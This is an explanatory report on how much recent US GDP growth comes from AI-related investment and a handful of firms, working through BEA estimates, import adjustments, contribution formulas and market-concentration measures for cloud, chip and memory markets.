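# How far US economic growth depends on AI investment and a few AI companies

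## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Spending on data centres, chips, servers and software for artificial intelligence (AI) has driven much of the recent growth in US business investment, and a small group of technology companies does most of that spending. Many commentators conclude from this that the US economy now depends on AI and on the fortunes of a few firms. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 (July to September) seemed to support them. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a period, grew at an annual rate of 3.4% after inflation, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the national accounts. Business investment grew at 12.7%, its fastest pace since 2020 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic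 Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Within that total, investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%, software at 9.6% and research and development at 7.5% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth estimate to 4.3%. A report by 牛 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, gives a fuller breakdown of the revised figures.

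| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate of growth | First estimate, 29 October | Second estimate, 25 November | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% | BEA |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% | 牛 |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% | Wiseman; 牛 |
| Business investment in equipment only | 20.9% | 21.8% | 牛 |
| Consumer spending plus private fixed investment | 4.9% | 5.8% | BEA |

Not all of the revision can be credited to AI, because roughly a third of it reflects lower measured inflation. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending, software and business investment "fueled by the AI buildout". But statisticians calculate real growth by removing inflation from the growth in dollar spending, so a lower estimate of inflation raises real growth even when nobody has spent more. Real GDP growth was revised up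 by 0.9 percentage points, while growth of GDP in current dollars rose by only 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%. The upward revision to software came mainly from new producer-price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

The 4.3% may change again, since BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, the third estimate raised growth from 1.6% to 2.1%. Haver Analytics' *Unusually Large Upward Revision in Third Estimate* (2026) attributed most of that increase to a lower figure for imports, which strongly affect any estimate of AI's part in growth.

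### Four claims in one

"The economy depends on AI" combines four claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. AI-related investment produces much of the growth in GDP.
2. A few companies carry that investment.
3. The share prices of those companies hold up household spending and business confidence.
4. A contraction in AI-related investment would cause a recession, meaning a broad fall in output and employment that lasts more than a few months.

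A few companies could do nearly all the AI investment and still add little to GDP if they imported most of their equipment. High share prices could keep households spending even in a year when those companies built nothing new. The economist Menzie Chinn argued in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that demand will stay strong as long as the stock market does, and that the market depends partly on the prospects of AI. His argument could still hold even if data centres added almost nothing to growth.

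A large contribution to growth also does not settle whether a recession would follow a contraction in AI investment, because other spending, most obviously on housing, might replace it. Investment in housing fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, by the first estimate, and has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Rainey wrote that data centres had squeezed out home building. Economists call this crowding out, when one kind of investment displaces another by raising interest rates or using up workers, power and materials. Wiseman blamed high mortgage rates and did not mention data centres. Both could be right if borrowing for AI has helped to push rates up, but the growth figures cannot show whether it has. If the AI boom ended, builders would regain more of the lost growth the larger the crowding out had been, because credit would become cheaper and more electricians would be available.

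To judge whether AI investment produces much of US growth, and whether that growth depends on a few companies, we need to know how many companies do the spending, how much their spending adds to GDP after subtracting imports, and how fast the economy would have grown without it. To judge whether share prices support household spending, and whether an AI downturn would cause a recession, we need to know how much of the stock market's value depends on AI, how much households spend because of their stock wealth, who finances the data centres, and how far investment could fall.

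### What GDP counts, and why imports come off

Economists add up GDP by kinds of spending. In the form that St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) sets out,

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is household consumption, I is private investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment covers buildings, machinery, software, research and development, new homes and additions to inventories. Consumption is by far the largest item. In the second quarter of 2018, the period the St. Louis Fed used as its example, it came to about 68% of GDP, and private investment to about 18%. A modest change in household spending can therefore outweigh a dramatic one in equipment, which is why the link from share prices to consumers needs separate study.

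Imports do not make the economy smaller, although the minus sign in front of M leads many readers to think so. C, I and G count what Americans buy, wherever the goods come from, while GDP measures only what the country produces. Statisticians subtract imports to remove foreign goods already counted as purchases.

When a data centre owner in Virginia buys a $300,000 server from a factory in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $300,000, so GDP does not change. The result is the same if the server spends a month in a distributor's warehouse, because additions to inventories also count as investment. If a plant in Texas instead assembles the server from $250,000 of imported parts and sells it for the same price, investment still rises by $300,000 but imports rise by only $250,000, so GDP rises by the $50,000 of work done in Texas. The wages of the electricians who wire up the server count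 in full towards GDP, whichever factory made it.

Official investment figures therefore give the gross contribution of AI spending, which includes imported equipment. The net contribution, which subtracts those imports, is smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three economists at the Bank of Italy, found that AI hardware gave an exceptional lift to demand in 2025 but raised US output less, because so much of the hardware came from abroad.

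Net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to 牛, who linked this to chips from Asia and servers assembled in Asia and Mexico. Imported servers add to investment and subtract from net exports, so the 3.21 points don't show that AI imports hurt growth. Crediting AI with the whole rise in investment while leaving out the imports would also be wrong. AI doesn't account for all of the 3.21 points, because exports fell that quarter and Americans import much besides servers.

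An imported server can still add to GDP once it runs, because the computing its owner sells to final users at home or abroad counts as American output. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that the services of new AI data centres could add about as much to GDP over the following quarters as the investment had added. They assumed that the new centres would stay as busy as existing ones and that prices would hold.

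### Rates, percentage points and shares of growth

American growth figures are usually annualised, meaning they give the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. Output in the third quarter was about 1.06% higher than in the second, which compounds to 4.3% over four quarters. Annualising can make quarterly increases look startling. The 37.4% rate for information processing equipment means that companies invested about 8% more in it than in the previous quarter.

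People arguing about AI often confuse percentage points of growth with percentages of growth. Economists split GDP growth into contributions, in percentage points, that sum to the total. A category's contribution is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of GDP, so a category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% contributes one point. Dividing the contribution by total growth gives the category's share of growth, which changes with the total even when the contribution stays the same. At the growth rates of 2025, one point would be 45% of growth in the second quarter (2.2%), 23% in the third (4.3%) and 500% in the fourth (0.2%).

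Positive contributions can add up to more than 100% of growth because others are negative. When net exports subtracted 3.21 points and growth was 4.3%, everything else together contributed about 7.5 points, or 175% of growth. The meaning of a claim that AI accounts for half of growth depends on whether imports have been subtracted and what period it covers. Knightley, writing for the bank ING, put technology investment at 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, put AI spending at about 0.73 points of the first quarter's 2.1% growth, or 35%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

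All such estimates also depend on what counts as AI. The national accounts have no line for it, so economists have to estimate it from categories such as computers, software and data centre construction. These include a bank's payroll software and a school's laptops as well as the machines that train chatbots. Sources also label the categories differently. The 37.4% that Wiseman gave for information processing equipment appears in Rainey as the figure for computers and related equipment, which sounds narrower.

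### Market value, output and two kinds of fall

A company's market value is the price of all its shares on a given day, while GDP is the value of what the country produces over a period. The two are often compared, which can help gauge how expensive shares are, but the comparison does not show how much of the economy a company accounts for. A firm with ten billion shares at $200 each, for example, has a market value of $2 trillion. If it sells $200 billion of goods in a year and buys $80 billion of parts and services from other firms, it contributes $120 billion to GDP that year, about a seventeenth of its market value.

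If the shares now drop by a quarter, the owners are $500 billion poorer on paper, but the firm's output has not changed. A drop in share prices like this is a market fall. An investment contraction is a drop in company spending on data centres and equipment, which directly lowers demand for builders, electricians and US-made components. A market fall can lead to an investment contraction if companies find it harder to raise money or lose confidence in future sales, but it does not always do so. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but official investment figures for those months are not yet out, so it is too early to know whether spending also fell.

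Investment adds to growth when it rises and subtracts from growth when it falls, so investment that stays high but stops rising adds nothing. If companies spent $500 billion on data centres in one year and $500 billion in the next, the direct contribution in the second year would be zero, even though building continued. Growth would slow by an amount that depends on how much of it had come from AI.

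### From chip designer to customer

Carpinelli and colleagues describe the chain of companies that the money passes through. The chain starts with chip designers, most of them American. Nvidia is the largest, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps companies such as Google design their own chips. Designers mostly leave manufacturing to others. Chip factories, known as fabs, cost tens of billions of dollars each. Asian firms, mainly TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, run most of the advanced ones, though some plants in the United States have begun production with public subsidies. Memory chips come from Asian makers and from Micron, which is American.

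Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro then fit the chips into racks with thousands of cheaper parts, from cooling equipment to network cards. This stage is the hardest to trace. Much of the work happens in Asia, and some happens in the United States and Mexico, close to the data centres that will use the machines.

The buyers are the data centre owners. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which analysts call hyperscalers and which together hold about 65% of the world cloud computing market. Meta runs data centres on a comparable scale, but mainly for its own services. Oracle and CoreWeave are among the smaller providers. Roughly half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States.

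Model developers come next. OpenAI and Anthropic train AI models and rent much of the computing they need from the data centre owners. They charge businesses for each use of a model and sell subscriptions. Customers come last, and may be households, companies, government offices or buyers abroad. Household subscriptions count in GDP as consumption, and foreign sales count as exports. When a company uses a chatbot to answer its own customers, the chatbot is an input, and its value counts in GDP only as part of the price of whatever the company sells.

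American firms are strongest at the two ends of the chain, designing chips and running data centres and models, while much of the manufacturing in between takes place abroad. Several firms also work at more than one stage. Google helps design chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells them to the public, and it does not publish separate accounts for its AI research. The number of companies the boom relies on therefore depends on which stage one counts.

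## Counting the companies the boom depends on

About a dozen companies dominate the supply chain from chip design to chatbots. Nine of them are American: Nvidia, Micron, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the advanced chips and memory. The risk is less widely spread than it would be among twelve independent companies, because these buy from one another and some own stakes in others. If four or five of them built fewer data centres, nearly all the rest would lose sales.

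### Two measures, worked through for cloud computing

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few firms, usually three or four. It does not depend on how those firms divide that share. Three firms with 20% each have the same combined share, 60%, as one firm with 58% and two with 1% each, although the second market is much closer to a monopoly.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) allows for this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

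HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In the example, the three equal firms add 1,200 points to the index, and the three unequal firms add 3,366. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of countless tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

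Cloud computing has the most complete published market shares. Synergy Research Group estimated that companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists Synergy's share estimates for 21 providers.

| Providers | Share of each | Squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 26%, 19%, 16% | 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 |
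| Oracle, Alibaba | 4% | 32 |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% | 12 |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI | about 1% | 12 |
| Total | about 90% | 1,358 |

The firms that share the remaining tenth of the market are too small to add more than about 10 points to the index. The top three hold 61%, and the index is about 1,360, roughly the score of a market with seven equal firms. Synergy rounds market shares to whole percentages, which could move the index by about 60 points either way.

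The same change can look larger or smaller depending on which of the two measures is used. The top three held 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so their combined share fell by only two points. The sum of their squared shares fell by 8%, from 1,410 to 1,293, because Amazon lost three points while Google gained three.

Published market shares also depend on how the market is defined. The 65% that Carpinelli and colleagues gave for the three hyperscalers came from another research firm, Omdia. For the fourth quarter of 2025, CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS' Lead Narrows* reported a combined 68%, although Synergy's individual shares for that quarter add up to 63%. The higher figure probably covers only public cloud services, where the three are stronger. Comparing 68% for one quarter with 61% for another would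 wrongly suggest a large drop.

### Shares at the other stages

Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than cloud computing. TSMC took 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and second-placed Samsung took 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share alone adds more than 5,200 points to the index. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, also counted companies that manufacture their own designs and expected TSMC's share to be 44% in 2026. Counting only contract chipmakers suits AI better, because Nvidia and Google cannot send their designs to a company that makes chips only for itself.

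The leading memory makers have changed places within a year. Samsung and SK Hynix together hold about two-thirds of the market for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rather than the 70% that commentators often cite. *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites third-quarter shares from the research firm Counterpoint of 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK Hynix and 21% for Micron. TrendForce's figures, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), are almost the same, at 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6%.

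| Stage | Period | Top three | Combined share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Q2 2026 | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 84% | about 5,350 | 1.9 | TrendForce |
| Memory (DRAM) | Q3 2026 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 88% | about 2,810 | 3.6 | 凤凰网 |
| Cloud computing | Q3 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | about 1,360 | 7.4 | Haranas |

Revenue shares reflect prices as well as quantities. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while the quantity of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. SK Hynix gained four percentage points of market share in a single quarter largely because it raised prices sharply for cloud customers, so the gain overstates how much more important its factories became to the world's supply.

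Nvidia is the clear leader in chip design, but its market share is hard to measure. It reported selling $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, almost as much as the $109.9 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned from their clouds in the third quarter. Google uses many of the AI chips it designs in its own data centres instead of selling them. Those chips have no market price, so any market share based on sales overstates Nvidia's dominance.

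A proper index cannot be calculated for frontier models because Google and Meta do not report what their models earn. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year before. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $5 billion a quarter. We cannot tell from these figures which developer is larger, because they are three quarters apart and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

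Neither figure can be added to cloud providers' revenue without counting some dollars twice. Anthropic spends part of its income on computing from Amazon and other providers, which report that money as their own sales. Synergy gives Anthropic 2% of the cloud infrastructure market, or about $3.4 billion. That is a fifth of the revenue Anthropic reported, so most of its sales must fall outside Synergy's definition of that market.

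### What the data centre owners spend

Capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, is the best guide to whose decisions drive the boom. The four largest American data centre owners spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025. Their results for that year, and the plans three of them announced early in 2026, show how the total breaks down.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of early 2026 |
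|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $130 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | about $118 billion | no plan for the calendar year |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

By August the expected total had grown. Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the five largest hyperscalers, a group that usually includes Oracle, would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia profits when investors believe such forecasts, so the 2027 figure deserves caution. The 2026 figure is more reliable because the companies had already published results for two quarters of that year.

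These totals are easy to misread. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, so it overstates what the company spends on computing. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figures don't match calendar years. It spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025 but about $118 billion in the calendar year 2025. All four companies also build abroad, so their worldwide capex overstates their investment in the US.

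Leases can have the opposite effect, making the count too low. Suppose a property company builds a $10 billion data centre and rents it to Meta for 15 years. If the contract counts as an ordinary rental, Meta's capex includes none of the $10 billion. The property company records the investment, and the national accounts still include it if the building is in the United States. A count based on hyperscalers' capex would miss both the spending and its dependence on Meta. Companies also differ in how they count finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit. Microsoft's headline capex includes their full value when they begin, whereas Meta's includes only the repayments it makes each year.

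### The few buyers behind the sales

Market shares describe sellers, but a seller may also depend on very few buyers, which economists call customer concentration. US accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue, though usually not by name. Two customers provided 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, up from 25% for the two largest a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). In the quarter to April 2026, three customers provided 54% of its $81.6 billion revenue, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

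These customers may not be the final users of the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual filing, separates direct customers, which include server makers, distributors and cloud companies, from indirect customers, which buy Nvidia's products through direct customers. One direct customer provided 22% of revenue in the financial year 2026, which ended in January. If, for example, Microsoft bought 6% of Nvidia's output itself and another 12% through two server makers that also build for Amazon, the filing could list both server makers as large customers and leave out Microsoft, even though Microsoft would be responsible for 18% of sales.

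Nvidia's split of its data centre revenue by type of buyer avoids this problem. The hyperscalers' share fell from 69% in the quarter to October 2025 to 55% in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, a hyperscaler share of 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Reporting the July figures in Fortune's *CFO Daily* column, Estrada (2026) called Nvidia's results the "toughest rebuttal yet" to people who see a bubble.

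The rebuttal is weaker than it looks because the other half includes "neoclouds", young companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips and rent them out. Some of their largest customers are hyperscalers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus. When CoreWeave buys chips to serve Microsoft, Nvidia counts the sale outside the hyperscale group even though the demand comes from a hyperscaler. Sales to industrial firms and governments spread the risk, but Nvidia reports them in the same line as sales to neoclouds.

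Cloud companies have the same problem with their order backlogs, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. Nvidia put the industry's total above $2 trillion in August 2026. Much of a company's backlog can come from one customer and so depend on that customer's ability to pay, though investors often treat a large backlog as proof of broad demand. Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion in January 2026 and said that about 45% of it, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. Oracle looked even more exposed. Its backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, and press reports put a single contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion over five years. Both companies' figures are most of a year old and may have changed.

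OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing power from more than one large cloud company, so a funding problem at either developer could hurt several of them in the same quarter. Nvidia and the memory makers would then lose orders from those clouds as well. An analyst who looked at the clouds one by one would see healthy orders at each and miss this shared risk.

Ownership also ties the firms together. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, as Carpinelli and colleagues describe. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it and gains when it does well. A crude way to allow for such ties is to treat linked firms as one. Combining two firms raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares, so joining Anthropic to Amazon adds 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points to the cloud index, and joining OpenAI to Microsoft adds 2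 × 19 × 1 = 38. The index would rise from about 1,360 to about 1,500. This modest increase is an upper limit for those two links, since the investors do not control the developers. The greater danger to the economy is that the firms fail together, and the HHI does not measure that risk because it was designed to show whether sellers could raise prices.

### Whether the concentration will last

Technology markets have often changed leaders, and some evidence suggests that this one will too. In DRAM, SK Hynix's market share fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, while that of CXMT, a Chinese maker, rose from 4% to 10%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. In cloud computing, SpaceX and Anthropic joined Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Among developers, Anthropic's twelvefold growth shows how quickly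 customers will move to a better or cheaper model.

Open-weight models could further reduce the developers' control of the market. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company can run the models without paying for each use. But a company that runs such a model still needs chips and a data centre. It may stop paying OpenAI but still pay Amazon, which still buys from Nvidia. Cheaper models would therefore spread revenue among more developers but change little in chips and data centres, where investment is heaviest. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers share open models.

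At those stages the case for entrenchment is stronger. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, markets with a handful of sellers, and point to the specialised know-how chipmakers need and the cost of their factories. Samsung shows how hard it is to catch up. Its share of contract chipmaking fell from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9% in mid-2026, according to *只差0.5个百分点！中芯国际晶圆代工逼近三星* (张, 2026). Lin Haokui (林浩葵), an analyst interviewed in the article, attributed much of the decline to a new transistor design that Samsung adopted before TSMC did. Too many of the chips were faulty, which affected some large customers. With fewer orders, Samsung had less production to learn from and less revenue to cover its equipment, so its process improved more slowly. Lin estimated that new orders take 18 to 24 months to become substantial revenue.

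Intel and Samsung are still competing with TSMC. Both released products with the latest generation of chips (2-nanometre) in the first quarter of 2026, before any TSMC customer did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung was also early with its previous design and lost customers anyway, so steady output at scale would be a better sign of future market share than a product launch. The order of the six largest contract chipmakers has not changed since the start of 2024.

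High memory profits reward CXMT for expanding, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earn most of them. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three will make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, which gives them ample money for new factories. Counterpoint does not expect the main new plants to start production until 2028. Until then, the three can lose a few points of market share to one another or to CXMT, but buyers will still depend on them for most of their supply.

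Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2023 and 61% three years later, while the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. Google took share mostly from Amazon, and new entrants barely reduced the three companies' combined share. It matters little to the US economy whether Amazon or Google leads, because either would build data centres and buy chips from the same suppliers.

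Newcomers also depend more on the boom than the firms they challenge do. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that consolidation would follow. A downturn would probably speed this up, as neoclouds ran short of money and larger rivals bought their data centres. Concentration would then rise while AI spending fell, so a rising concentration index would not by itself mean that the economy had become more dependent on AI.

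## Measuring what AI spending adds to GDP growth

A company's total capex does not show how much its spending adds to growth, because only the increase from the previous year counts. Fortune (2026) reported a forecast by the investment firm Apollo that hyperscalers would spend about $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. The four largest data centre owners had already spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the forecast implied an increase of at most $240 billion, or about 0.75% of GDP. The contribution to real US growth would be smaller, because some of that money pays for sites abroad and imported servers, and some only covers higher prices.

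Economists who want the contribution to growth usually start from the national accounts instead, in four steps:

1. Choose the categories of investment that serve AI, such as computers, software and data centre construction.
2. Multiply each category's share of GDP by its growth rate.
3. Add up the results to get the gross contribution.
4. Subtract the contribution of net imports (imports minus exports) of the same goods to get the net contribution.

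Most of the disagreement between published estimates comes from the choice of categories and the treatment of imports.

### The formula used by Federal Reserve staff

Soto and colleagues set out their method in the appendix to their July 2026 note. In simplified form, the contribution of one category is

C = s × 4 × g

where C is the contribution in percentage points, s is the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter, measured in current dollars, and g is the category's percentage growth since that quarter, after inflation. Multiplying by four turns quarterly growth into an annual rate. The full formula adds a correction for compounding in GDP growth, but it comes to less than a hundredth of a point even when GDP grows at 4.3%.

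For example, companies bought computers and related equipment at an annual rate of $281 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.9% of GDP. In the fourth quarter, that rate rose 15.8% to $325 billion, which contributed 0.009 × 4 × 15.8 = 0.57 points to annualized GDP growth. This calculation uses growth in dollars, but it matches the figure Soto and colleagues calculated from inflation-adjusted data, so computer prices probably changed little that quarter.

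A common shortcut is to multiply a category's share of GDP by its published annual growth rate. This works well for slow-growing categories but overstates the contribution of fast-growing ones, because published rates are compounded. In the first quarter of 2025, computer investment rose by about 19.5%, which BEA published as an annual rate of 103.7%. Computer investment had been about 0.62% of GDP, so the formula gives 0.48 percentage points and the shortcut gives 0.64. BEA's own figure is 0.48, according to *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database.

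Soto and colleagues add up four categories: software, data centre construction, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. They then add the contribution of net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which is usually negative. Because some imported computers go to households, whose purchases are not part of business investment, they count only a fraction w of this trade:

w = CG / (CG + CS)

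CG is total imports of capital goods (equipment that businesses use), and CS is total imports of consumer goods, excluding food and cars. If a country imported $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, w would be 0.6, and the calculation would subtract 60% of the imports' contribution. Exports have their own weight, calculated the same way.

The data that Soto and colleagues published with the note give these results, in percentage points of annualised GDP growth:

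| Quarter | Software | Data centres and power | Computers | Gross | Net exports of computers | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

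In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before net imports are subtracted and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after. Axios reported the 0.73 points as AI spending's contribution and then mentioned the 0.45 points lost to imports, which could lead readers to subtract imports twice. GDP grew at a 2.1% rate that quarter, so AI-related investment supplied 56% of growth before imports and 35% after.

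### What counts as AI

Software makes up more than 60% of the net contribution over those five quarters, and it is the category in which AI's part is hardest to identify. It added an average of 0.31 points to growth in 2025, up from 0.12 in 2023 and 2024. But it had added 0.32 points in 2022, a year that was almost over when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The apparent AI software boom of about 0.2 points in 2025 therefore depends on comparing that year with 2023 and 2024 rather than with 2022.

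Spending on computers gives a clearer signal. Its contribution to GDP growth averaged roughly zero in 2022 and 0.45 percentage points in 2025. The category still includes ordinary office machines, which the national accounts do not separate from AI servers. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) counts the whole category, assuming that AI explains the vast majority of the recent increase. It makes the same assumption about software, where the 2022 figures give more reason for doubt.

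Economists can instead extend the pre-2023 spending trend and count only spending above it as AI spending. Soto and colleagues mention this method but warn that it becomes less reliable over time, because other changes also push spending away from the old trend. For example, if a company put off replacing its laptops in 2023 and replaces them this year, the purchase would count as AI spending.

Soto and colleagues exclude communication equipment because the category includes mobile phones and broadcasting gear, but this also removes the networking equipment that connects AI servers. Barron's' *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy* included networking equipment and estimated that AI hardware contributed one percentage point to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve note's figure for computers alone was 0.57 points. The Barron's estimate for software and research and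 development (R&D) combined was another 0.5 points. Software alone added 0.12 by the Federal Reserve figures, so R&D probably accounts for most of the 0.5.

R&D spending, like software spending, includes work unrelated to AI. Training an AI model can count as R&D, but so can developing a drug or a car engine. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, St. Louis Fed, 2026) includes R&D along with hardware, software and data centres, and compares the current boom with that of the late 1990s. Because R&D spending rarely falls, including it usually raises the estimate, regardless of how much of the research involves AI.

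A wider definition does not always give a higher number, however. Carpinelli and colleagues reported that investment in information processing equipment other than computers grew at a 42.5% rate in the first quarter of 2025, then fell at rates of about 13% in each of the next two. Measuring the whole category instead of computers alone would therefore make the boom look larger in the first quarter and smaller in the next two.

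### How much of the equipment is imported

Carpinelli and colleagues found that US imports of computers, peripherals and parts were worth more than half of all investment in information processing equipment. Server imports almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025 from the same months of 2024, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. According to Knightley, by mid-2026 the US was importing about $60 billion of computers, peripherals and semiconductors a month and exporting about $17 billion.

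AI goods have also become a larger share of US imports. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimated that they rose from 15% of imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, Axios reported. About half of these goods were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Analysts at the firm Euler calculated a share of 28% for the third quarter of 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). They counted semiconductors, computers, components and telecommunications equipment, so their figure is not directly comparable with Waugh's.

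Subtracting a fixed percentage of investment for imports would be inaccurate because the share that imports offset changes too much from quarter to quarter. In the Federal Reserve figures, net imports offset the whole contribution of computers to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, about 3% of it in the second and third, and more than all of it in the fourth. Over the whole of 2025, they offset 63%.

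Much of this variation comes from stockpiling. When companies expect a tariff, they import servers early and store them. GDP is still measured correctly, because the stored servers count as additions to inventories. But economists who subtract imports from business investment leave out inventories, so AI's net contribution looks too small. When companies install the servers a quarter or two later, investment rises, inventories fall and there are few new imports to subtract, so the contribution looks too large.

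Imports of computers grew at a 236% annual rate in the first quarter of 2025, before the main tariff announcements, and growth slowed to 24% by the third. Net exports added 1.59 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter, and CME Group (2025) suggested that companies were holding back on imports because they had already stocked up. These shifts in timing can make a single quarter's net figure misleading even when the data are accurate. Averaging over a full year removes much of the distortion.

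### The weight on consumer imports

The weight that Soto and colleagues apply to imports is meant to remove computers bought by households, but it depends on imports of every kind, including consumer goods such as medicines, clothes and toys. If Americans imported more medicines, the weight would fall and AI's net contribution would rise, even if server imports stayed the same. They call their approach imperfect and note that the official tables do not separate imports for consumption from imports for investment.

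BEA publishes another measure, final sales of computers, that does not need this weight. It counts computers that households, companies and governments buy, and subtracts the imported ones. By this measure, computers contributed 0.01 points to growth in 2025, according to FRED. The quarterly BEA figures in FRED tend to be lower than the Federal Reserve note's figures for computers after imports. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the BEA figure was −0.31 points and the Federal Reserve figure was −0.04. For the first quarter of 2026, the BEA figure was −0.09 and the Federal Reserve figure was 0.14. Over the four quarters to March 2026, the BEA measure averaged 0.06 points and the Federal Reserve figures for computers averaged 0.20.

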